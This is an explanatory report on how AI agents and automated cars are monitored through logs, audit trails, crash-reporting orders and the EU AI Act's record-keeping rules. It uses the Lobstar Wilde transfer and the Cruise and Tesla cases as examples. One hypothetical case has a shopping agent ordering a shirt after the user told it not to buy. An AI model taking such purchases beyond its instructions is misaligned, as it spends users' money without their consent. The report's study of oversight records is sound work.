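# Monitoring AI Development and Use: Reporting Rules, Action Logs and Audit Trails

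## What there is to monitor, and what a log can show

AI monitoring means gathering information about which AI systems organisations are building, who uses them and what the systems do. Governments want this information to help them regulate a technology that changes quickly, and courts and injured parties want it once something has gone wrong. Part of it reaches them through reports that companies must make by law. Much of the rest is in logs, which are time-ordered records of events that a system makes automatically while it runs.

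Logs matter most for agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, with little human direction. A tool call is a model's request that makes other software act, for instance by running a command, querying a database or sending a payment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to automatically record their activities in detail. Whether those records settle a dispute depends on what they contain and who holds them.

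### A transfer to explain

In February 2026 an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde sent about 52 million units of a cryptocurrency to a stranger on the social network X who had asked for roughly $320. An investigator would need to find out what happened, which system did it and who started that system.

The blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, records the sending wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount and the time. It doesn't show whether a transfer was a theft, a gift or a typing error, and published explanations of this one differed. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, put the loss at $441,000 and blamed a misreading of the stranger's request. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued the same tokens at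 about $250,000 and reported that the agent had sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of the intended 52,439.

Nik Pash, who built the agent, gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash. He starts several hours before the transfer, when the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash opened a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent recovered its habits, including buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to give to people who begged online, but not the fact that its wallet already held five per cent of the token's supply, a gift from the stranger who had created it. The software normally prompts the agent to save such facts to disk before compressing a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. The agent then bought about $300 of tokens, checked the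 balance only after the purchase, and sent everything in the wallet.

Pash's version explains more than the others, and he had the session files to work from. Outsiders have only his reading of those files, because his post quotes the error message from the crash but not the steps of the transfer. Attribution (establishing which system, account, person or organisation was behind an action) was easy here because Pash came forward. If he had kept quiet, the investigator would have started with a wallet address and a social media account.

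### Development and use, watching and looking back

The Lobstar Wilde case falls under the monitoring of use, which covers deployed systems, the accounts that run them and the agents that act through them. Monitoring of development covers training runs, the chips they require and a company's internal tests. Outsiders may have no contact with a system at that stage. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should at least require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. One common yardstick for such reporting duties is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

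Internal tests are part of development, but a test of an agent leaves much the same kind of record as a customer's use of it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the record of a test into what the agent received, what it did step by step, and what it produced. Even what the agent received can be hard to recover, because some of the instructions come from the test, some from the company that supplies the model, and some from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and feedback.

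Monitoring can also happen either as events unfold or afterwards. A bank can watch payments continuously and freeze a suspicious one, or an auditor can read the payment history a month later. The same software can often do both jobs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes and several other bodies, describes "scanners" that search logs for patterns either while a model runs or afterwards. Looking back lets investigators ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time, but only if somebody captured the evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, warns that the text an attacker used to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly, before or during the run, and may be gone when the investigation begins.

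### Four kinds of record

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway.

| Record | What it is | What it would hold in the shirt case |
|---|---|---|
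| Log | A time-ordered record of events that a system makes automatically | Times of each model response and tool call, error codes, the amount of text processed |
| Action log | A log of what an AI system did to the world outside it | The search on the shop's site and the order |
| Transcript | The full text of one run: instructions, the model's output and reasoning, tool calls and results | The words "do not buy it", whatever the model wrote before ordering, the order request and the shop's reply |
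| Audit trail | Logs and human decision records, linked so that an outsider can follow an outcome back to its causes and the people responsible | All of this, joined to the user's grant of access to the account, the shop's order and the card charge |

The action log alone shows an ordinary purchase, because the instruction that makes it a fault is in the transcript. The meaning of "log" varies, and Dubois and colleagues use it for any record that comes from using an AI system, including transcripts. Not every transcript includes reasoning. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts only reasoning that the agent explicitly exposes as it runs.

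An audit trail differs from the other three because it includes people's decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live that day, which standing instructions and settings it used, and who approved its release. In many firms, those facts are scattered across configuration files, software-release records and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals, and waivers of the usual controls, in the same sequence as the technical events. They acknowledge that the trail would establish the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview its staff.

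### Who holds the pieces

Several parties may hold part of the evidence. The developer, the organisation that trains a model, has the training records and the results of internal tests. EU law instead uses the term "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, like the bank with its chatbot. The user gives the instructions, and may have the whole transcript if the agent runs on the user's own machine. A cloud host rents out the computers and knows how much computing power each customer uses. An affected third party, such as a shop or the owner of a deleted database, sees only the requests that reached its own systems. An authority, whether a regulator, a police force or a court, usually starts with no evidence and depends on its power to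 make the others hand over what they have.

One person can fill several of these roles, as Pash did. In the shirt case, they were split among three companies. The shop can prove that the order came through the user's account, the company behind the agent can produce the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can produce the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted a permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent company's systems. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that travels with every request and appears in every company's records.

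Someone has to be responsible for joining up the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and that deployers configure and protect it. Where several agents work together, it recommends that whoever operates the software coordinating them keep the trail coherent. These recommendations are not legally binding.

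### Two proposals

In 2021, the argument for monitoring AI was mostly that governments knew too little about it. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that states use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by convening experts from time to time. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, meaning to gather information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, meaning to repeat the measurements to detect changes. Universities and companies could do some of the work, but government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets, partly so that its own staff learned to analyse the technology.

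Whittlestone and Clark's plan covered both systems already in use and new capabilities. For systems in use, they wanted a continuous stream of test results in place of occasional audits. Their template was a 2019 exercise in which the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. For new capabilities, officials would count research papers, follow scores on standard tests and use publications to estimate how much computation went into a result. Large concentrations of computing power could serve as an early warning, because language models' potential for benefit and harm grows with the computation that goes into them.

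According to a footnote, governments would examine what an ordinary customer could get and would not seek privileged access to company information. Elsewhere the paper allows that companies might share confidential information about security threats, but it doesn't propose requiring them to. This leaves a large gap, since a model that a company trains and keeps to itself appears in no publication or price list. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting to address that gap. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, there would be harmful deployments that officials lacked the tools to address, hurried lawmaking after unpleasant surprises, and measurement schemes that industry paid for and shaped to its own interests. They gave no date or measure by which anyone could check these predictions.

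*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers what agents do once they are in use, including use inside the company that built them. The researchers worried that an agent can take many consequential steps before a human notices, and can start other agents to help it. They assessed three measures, mainly for "deployers", by which they meant companies that run agents on behalf of users.

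An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that identifies the agent and, where wanted, whoever is responsible for it. It might be a watermark on an image or a line of text in a request to a website. Real-time monitoring means automatically checking an agent's activity as it happens, with the option of blocking a step or pausing for the user's approval. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, but misses harm that nobody can recognise at the time. Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later study, so they cover more than an action log does. The company that runs the agent can log all its inputs and outputs. A shop or other outside service can log only its own interactions with the agent, but it can more easily see their effects there.

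The measures can work together. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it can use an identifier in the transactions to find the company that runs the agent, and that company's logs may lead to the user and the instructions. But real-time monitoring doesn't require stored logs, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages automatically without keeping anyone's chats. Some cloud companies were selling business customers access on this basis in 2024. This helps customers protect trade secrets, but it may leave investigators with no records, even when the system was closely monitored.

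Chan and colleagues spend much of their paper on the dangers of their own proposals. If agents handle people's errands, correspondence and money, information about the agents is also information about the people, and it is easier to collect than it was by watching people directly because it passes through a few companies. The paper therefore recommends collecting no more than the risk warrants and giving each reader only the detail they need, from summary statistics to identifiable records. It cites as a precedent the US futures market regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a set threshold.

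Agents that people run for themselves are harder to monitor, because there is no deployer between the user and the agent. Cloud hosts could ask large customers to prove they had adopted the measures, and websites could turn away agents without a trusted identifier. But a few companies dominate cloud computing, and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Users might also have to choose agents from certified companies that log too much. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues did not advocate immediate adoption and suggested starting with voluntary standards, though they conceded that malicious users might escape them.

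Two years later, adoption was uneven. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while twelve provided no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Seven published stable identifying details that a website could check. The reviewers relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the products, so some companies may keep fuller logs than the reviewers found.

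### Five questions to ask of any record

The same questions apply to a car's crash recorder, an agent's transcript and a company's report on a training run.

1. What goes into the record? The choice runs from brief summaries to every input and output, and more detail brings higher costs and a greater intrusion on privacy.
2. Who holds it, and for how long? The retention period is the time for which the holder must or may keep a record. Harm that emerges slowly can outlast it.
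3. Who can demand it? Under a draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, consumer agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to the user. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), that duty falls away if the user has already told the agent to delete them, which would be little help to a shop in a dispute with that user.
4. What protects its integrity? A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes or deletions, but it cannot make a false entry true. It therefore also matters who wrote the entries. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that compares an agent's own account of its work with a separate capture of the commands it ran and the files it changed.
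5. What does it leave out? The gap may be a conversation that nobody saved, a step on another company's system, or a fact that seemed too ordinary to write down, like the balance of Lobstar Wilde's wallet before the purchase.

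## Crash recorders and reporting rules for automated cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has regulated crash recorders in cars since 2006, well before AI agents existed. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports alert NHTSA to a crash so that it can request more information, including the evidence kept by the car's recorder.

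A crash record has to show different things depending on how much of the driving the car does, which engineers grade in levels. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a robotaxi, needs no driver within its limits. Under US rules, Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and only Level 3 and above count as an "automated driving system".

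### What the event data recorder keeps

An event data recorder, usually housed in the airbag control unit, stores data from a car's last seconds before a crash. While the car is running, the recorder continually overwrites a temporary buffer with new data. If an airbag fires or the impact passes a set threshold, it copies the buffer into permanent memory. A capacitor supplies the power if the crash has cut off the battery.

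NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes the existing standard for crash recorders and sets a stricter one. Under the existing standard, a recorder must keep five seconds of speed, accelerator or throttle position, and brake status (on or off), at two readings a second. The standard applies to steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control only if the manufacturer chooses to record them. The new standard covers the same seven items for 20 seconds at ten readings a second, raising the readings per item from 11 to 201. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 13 metres between readings under the existing standard and less than three under the new one.

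NHTSA chose 20 seconds based on a Virginia Tech study. Five-second recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 64 per cent of the intersection crashes studied and 88 per cent of the crashes where the car left the road. In separate data from everyday driving, 20 seconds was enough to capture 90 per cent of drivers' actions before a crash. SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected that some older recorders in the study registered steering only beyond 16 degrees and that the cars lacked modern safety systems. NHTSA replied that finer steering data would not have changed the result.

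No car has to meet the new standard yet. The original deadline was September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the start to September 2028, when a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply. The share rises each year and reaches 100 per cent in September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. Carmakers had argued that they needed more memory and larger capacitors, although NHTSA put the cost at between $0.87 and $2.20 a car. US law doesn't require cars to have recorders, and the industry's trade association warned that some manufacturers might switch theirs off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA gave that risk as one reason for the delay. Switching them off would be a loss, because NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a compliant recorder.

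Under a 2015 law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee, and anyone else needs a legal exception to read it. The manufacturer must also make a download tool commercially available, so an investigator with the owner's consent needs nothing else from the manufacturer to read the recorder.

But neither the old standard nor the new one requires recorders to log whether driver assistance or automated driving was switched on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving driver assistance would require more data than the rule does. NHTSA agreed that extra data might help but said that Congress had asked it only how long recorders should run. It left the matter for a possible future rule.

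### Recording who was driving

An event data recorder can establish a car's speed and when it braked, but identical readings could count against different parties depending on whether a person or the car was driving. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes half a second before it hits the vehicle in front. The late braking counts against the driver if a person was driving, and against the manufacturer if the car was driving itself. If the car had asked the driver to take over some seconds earlier, the dispute shifts to whether the driver had enough warning and responded to it.

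*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. It requires a separate device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, to record interactions between the system and the driver. The device records events such as the system switching on or off, the driver overriding it, and the system asking the driver to take over (a "transition demand"). If the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the danger, such as stopping, and the device records that too.

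According to NHTSA, the event data recorder keeps a series of measurements for reconstructing a crash, while the automated-driving recorder keeps time-stamped flags showing whether a human or the machine was driving. An investigator in the motorway case would use the flags to work out who was in control at each moment and the measurements to work out what the car was doing.

According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the responsible UN working party agreed that the device's primary purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Others could use the data to decide liability, but that was not the main aim of the requirements. The device's list of handovers can show that the system was driving, but not what its cameras detected or why it failed to brake.

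Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. It originally limited automated lane-keeping to 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h. Installing a recorder does not determine who can read its data. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car will store it. The parallel UN regulation on event data recorders leaves retrieval tools and methods to national or regional rules.

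The United States has no equivalent requirement. In its May 2026 rule on recording times, NHTSA declined a request from a group within the engineering body IEEE to adopt a technical standard for automated-driving recorders, saying this was outside the rule's scope. The agency is helping to draft a global regulation on automated driving that may cover such recorders, and the United States is one of three countries that chair the UN group on the subject, according to a May 2026 status report on GlobalAutoRegs. A US vote for that regulation would oblige NHTSA to begin considering a domestic rule, but not to adopt one.

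### The Standing General Order

NHTSA learns of many crashes involving these systems through an order first issued in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names and serves with it (106 in May 2026), not to individual drivers. A company must report a crash on a public road in the United States if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30-second margin prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed back control just before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it.

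| Deadline | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company has notice | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle has to be towed |
| The 15th of the following month | No report | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

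"Notice" includes information from any source, such as the car's own data, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. AI developers in some places now have to report serious incidents too, but this order has been in force longer and has produced thousands of reports.

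The deadlines have loosened over time. The 2021 order required companies to notify NHTSA of serious crashes within 24 hours, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a second amendment that added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. The 2025 version abolished the one-day reports and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also ended duplicate reports by several companies on the same crash, monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and scheduled updates when nothing had changed.

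NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, kept those terms after public comment. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous version, and file about 9,600 reports and updates. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

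The reports don't include the number of miles driven, so they can't show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for such comparisons. Companies don't have to report near misses or most minor bumps in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

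A report also gives only the company's account of what happened, in a form and a written narrative. The company doesn't have to attach the car's logs or video, although NHTSA can demand them in a follow-up investigation. The public may see even less, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for.

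### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

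Cruise had video of the whole sequence, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began to brief officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw that day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

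Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to play the full video and let officials see for themselves what had happened, but that internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly. It also found that nobody told them the car had dragged the woman. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, not a deliberate cover-up. The internet problems may explain what officials missed in the video meetings, but they are a weaker defence of the written reports.

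| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty under a consent order, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

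Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension was a heavier sanction because it stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in its home city, and two days later Cruise paused them nationwide.

A similar omission would still be possible under the current order. Companies must correct certain fields, including the car's movement before the crash, when they learn something new, but they report what the car did after the first impact in the free-text narrative. In 2026, some commenters on the order asked for independent verification of the reports, and one suggestion was a cryptographic ledger to protect records from later changes. NHTSA declined, arguing that such design requirements did not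 belong in a reporting order, that verification would delay urgent information, and that it already checks reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

The Cruise case gives this argument some support, since California's officials learned about the dragging from a source other than Cruise. The officials also had an advantage that a crash victim lacks, because Cruise needed their permission to operate.

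### Benavides v. Tesla and the deleted file

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

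It was clear without an automated-driving recorder that Autopilot was on and that McGee was responsible for supervising it. The dispute was over how much of the blame belonged to Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash. An event data recorder must keep speed and accelerator position, among other data. But the plaintiffs needed to know what Autopilot had detected on the road ahead and how it had responded, which an event data recorder doesn't keep.

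The car had made such a record. Within minutes of the crash, it sent a file with video and Autopilot data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Police recovered the Autopilot computer from the wreck, but Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. The plaintiffs then brought in an outside expert, a hacker known as greentheonly. He recovered the data from a copy of the computer's memory and found evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything on purpose, and that the data supported its case against the driver.

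On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Jurors don't give reasons, so no one knows how much the recovered file affected the verdict, but without it the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence of what Autopilot had detected.

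In both cases the car recorded what investigators needed, but the company controlled access to the recording. A recorder then helps an authority only if the authority can compel the company to hand over the data or can get it another way. California could threaten Cruise's permits and had the full video within eleven days. The Benavides family needed a lawsuit and an expert who could recover a deleted file, and it took them years.

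For event data recorders, federal rules largely avoid this problem by giving the data to the car's owner and requiring a download tool. Those rules don't cover the video and sensor data that a company collects on its own servers. The IEEE group's proposal to NHTSA would have partly addressed the problem by using encrypted digital keys to protect recorder data in the car from tampering while letting the owner, and others with a legal right, read it. NHTSA said adopting the proposal would require a separate rulemaking.

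## The European Union's duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act extends record-keeping from cars to a much wider range of systems. Article 12 requires every "high-risk" AI system to be able to log events automatically, and other articles set out who must keep the logs and who can demand them. Stand-alone high-risk systems serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or face recognition. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

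Most AI systems are not high-risk in this sense. An agent that manages a cryptocurrency wallet for its owner, as Lobstar Wilde did, needs no log under the Act. The Act entirely exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Cars remain under vehicle legislation. No company has to follow the logging rules yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

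### What the three articles require

Article 12 is a rule about design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

1. Identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has substantially modified it.
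2. Helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which is its continuing check on how the system performs after sale.
3. Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

One set of log entries can serve all three purposes. In a guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests that an AI system that delivers insulin should log the time, type and amount of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after the dose, and any alerts. A run of low readings would reveal a danger to the patient. The manufacturer could compare the readings with those of other patients, and the clinic could decide whether to stop using the system.

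Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an employer runs recruitment software on its own servers, the provider may hold no logs, and if the software is a cloud service, the employer may hold none. Many products also depend on a model from a third company, which may have the only copy of the exact text the model received. The amended Act requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but that requirement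 doesn't mention logs.

Article 12 requires that systems be able to generate logs, and the other two articles require companies to keep whatever logs the system generates, but none of the three expressly requires anyone to switch logging on. This gap is probably small in practice, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and a provider can instruct its customers to leave logging on.

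### One entry for a face search

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It is the only use for which Article 12 lists what the log must contain. In the invented log entry below, police officers use a new system in March 2028 to compare a face from a shop's security camera with a database of wanted people.

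| Item that Article 12(3) requires | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Start of use | 14 March 2028, 10:02:07 |
| End of use | 14 March 2028, 10:02:15 |
| Reference database | National database of wanted persons |
| Input data that led to a match | Face from camera image 0417 (file attached) |
| People who verified the result | Officers 2281 and 3094 |

The log names two officers because, under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act doesn't specify whose names the log should contain in that case.

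The entry meets the minimum list, but it omits whom the system matched, how certain the match was and whether the two officers agreed with it. It also omits the software version, who requested the search and why. It includes the name of the database, but such databases change constantly, so an investigator could not repeat the search without a copy from that day. The list covers only input that led to a match, so the log can leave out every unsuccessful search. An investigator could not then tell from the log how many faces the police had checked, or how often the system had failed to recognise someone in the database.

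Even the phrase "each use" is open to interpretation. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and identifying people. Under that definition, the log for a system that monitors a railway station for eight hours might need only one start time and one end time. The log would not show when a particular passenger walked past unless each matched image had its own timestamp.

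The three general purposes apply to face recognition as well, so a provider that logged only the minimum would be taking a risk. A deployer probably could not monitor the system for false matches without a record of the results. AESIA's sample record for a system that recognises staff arriving at work adds to the minimum the result, the confidence level, any errors, the camera, the location, the purpose and any software changes. For police searches of recorded images, Article 26(10) also requires the police to document each use in the case file and to show that documentation, except for sensitive operational data, to the authorities on request.

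### What a recruitment system would have to record

There is no minimum list of events for recruitment systems, so the provider has to work out from the three purposes which events to record. The log must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

Two providers of the same kind of software could keep different logs and both call them appropriate. For example, a recruiter might use software to rank 300 job applicants and then read the top 20 applications. A provider that wanted a small log could record the time of each ranking, the software version, the number of applications, any errors and a monthly measure of accuracy. A more cautious provider would add, for each applicant, the facts the software took from the CV, the score, whether the recruiter opened the application, and any decision to overrule the ranking.

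The difference would matter if a 58-year-old applicant complained that the software marked down older people. An authority could use the small log to confirm that the right version had run without errors, but not to compare the scores of older and younger applicants. The fuller log would allow that comparison if the CV data indicated age. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so the authority could argue that the provider should have logged the scores. The provider could reply that it tests for bias separately and that storing a profile of every applicant creates a privacy risk. The question will stay open until the rule applies and an authority or court decides a case.

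AESIA favours a log close to the fuller one. Its sample log for a system that assesses staff for promotion includes each candidate's profile and scores, the assessors' comments, the final decision and the reasons for it, and an alert if the system keeps favouring one gender or ethnic group. But the guide is not binding, and the agency describes its samples as illustrations that each organisation should adapt.

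The wording is loose for good reason. A list that suited an insulin system would be useless for recruitment, and a list long enough for both would make companies collect personal data they didn't need. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, adds that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging can slow the system down. But the loose wording also lets the provider make the first decision about what to record, even though the provider may later be the subject of a complaint.

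Six months is a short minimum for a case like this one, because an applicant may not suspect discrimination until she hears from others who had the same experience. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the second year, an authority could therefore read how the provider designed the software but find no record of how it scored her.

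### Who can demand the logs

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs under its control upon a "reasoned request", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. Article 21 doesn't cover deployers, but Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with the authorities, and Article 74 subjects them to the EU's general powers of product inspection, which include demanding documents and data. Providers and deployers that violate their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies.

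National authorities do most of the supervision, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems instead. These include many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment product from a company that trained its own model. If a firm built the same product on another company's model, a national authority would supervise it. In both cases, an unrelated employer using the product would answer to a national authority, so investigating one complaint might require help from two regulators to obtain the provider's and the employer's logs.

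The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office detailed powers over the companies it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records in any medium, seal them during an inspection and ask staff to explain them. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation risks a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. The office can also order a company to retain any data the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power could be especially useful because a company may otherwise delete logs after six months. However, the office has to learn of the problem before the logs are deleted.

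Article 77 originally let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, request documentation directly from companies. Under the amended version, they apply to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product safety), which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. The amendment also widened "documentation" to "any information or documentation", which more clearly includes logs. The European Union presented the change as a clarification and preserved any power these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly.

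The Act gives the rejected applicant no right to see the log, but she can complain to an authority. Article 86 also entitles her to an explanation from the employer if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### Later changes and missing reasons

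An authority with access to a log still needs to know whether anyone has edited it. The three logging articles don't expressly require protection against later changes. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That arguably includes an outsider's attack on the log, but it doesn't cover a provider that edits its own log, because the provider is not an unauthorised third party.

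A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, goes further by requiring digital products to protect stored data against changes the user has not authorised. The amended AI Act confirms that a high-risk system that meets that law's relevant requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules. This protection, too, is mainly against outsiders, since an employer that uses the recruitment system could authorise a change itself.

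The AI Act penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request, with a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for larger companies. This would apply to a company that handed over a doctored log, but only if someone discovered the change. The logging articles don't require logs to be tamper-evident. AESIA recommends more ordinary precautions, such as recording who has read the logs, documenting every deletion and keeping anything relevant to legal proceedings. It also suggests that someone outside the teams that develop and administer the system could be in charge of capturing the records, which would make it harder for the people under investigation to alter them.

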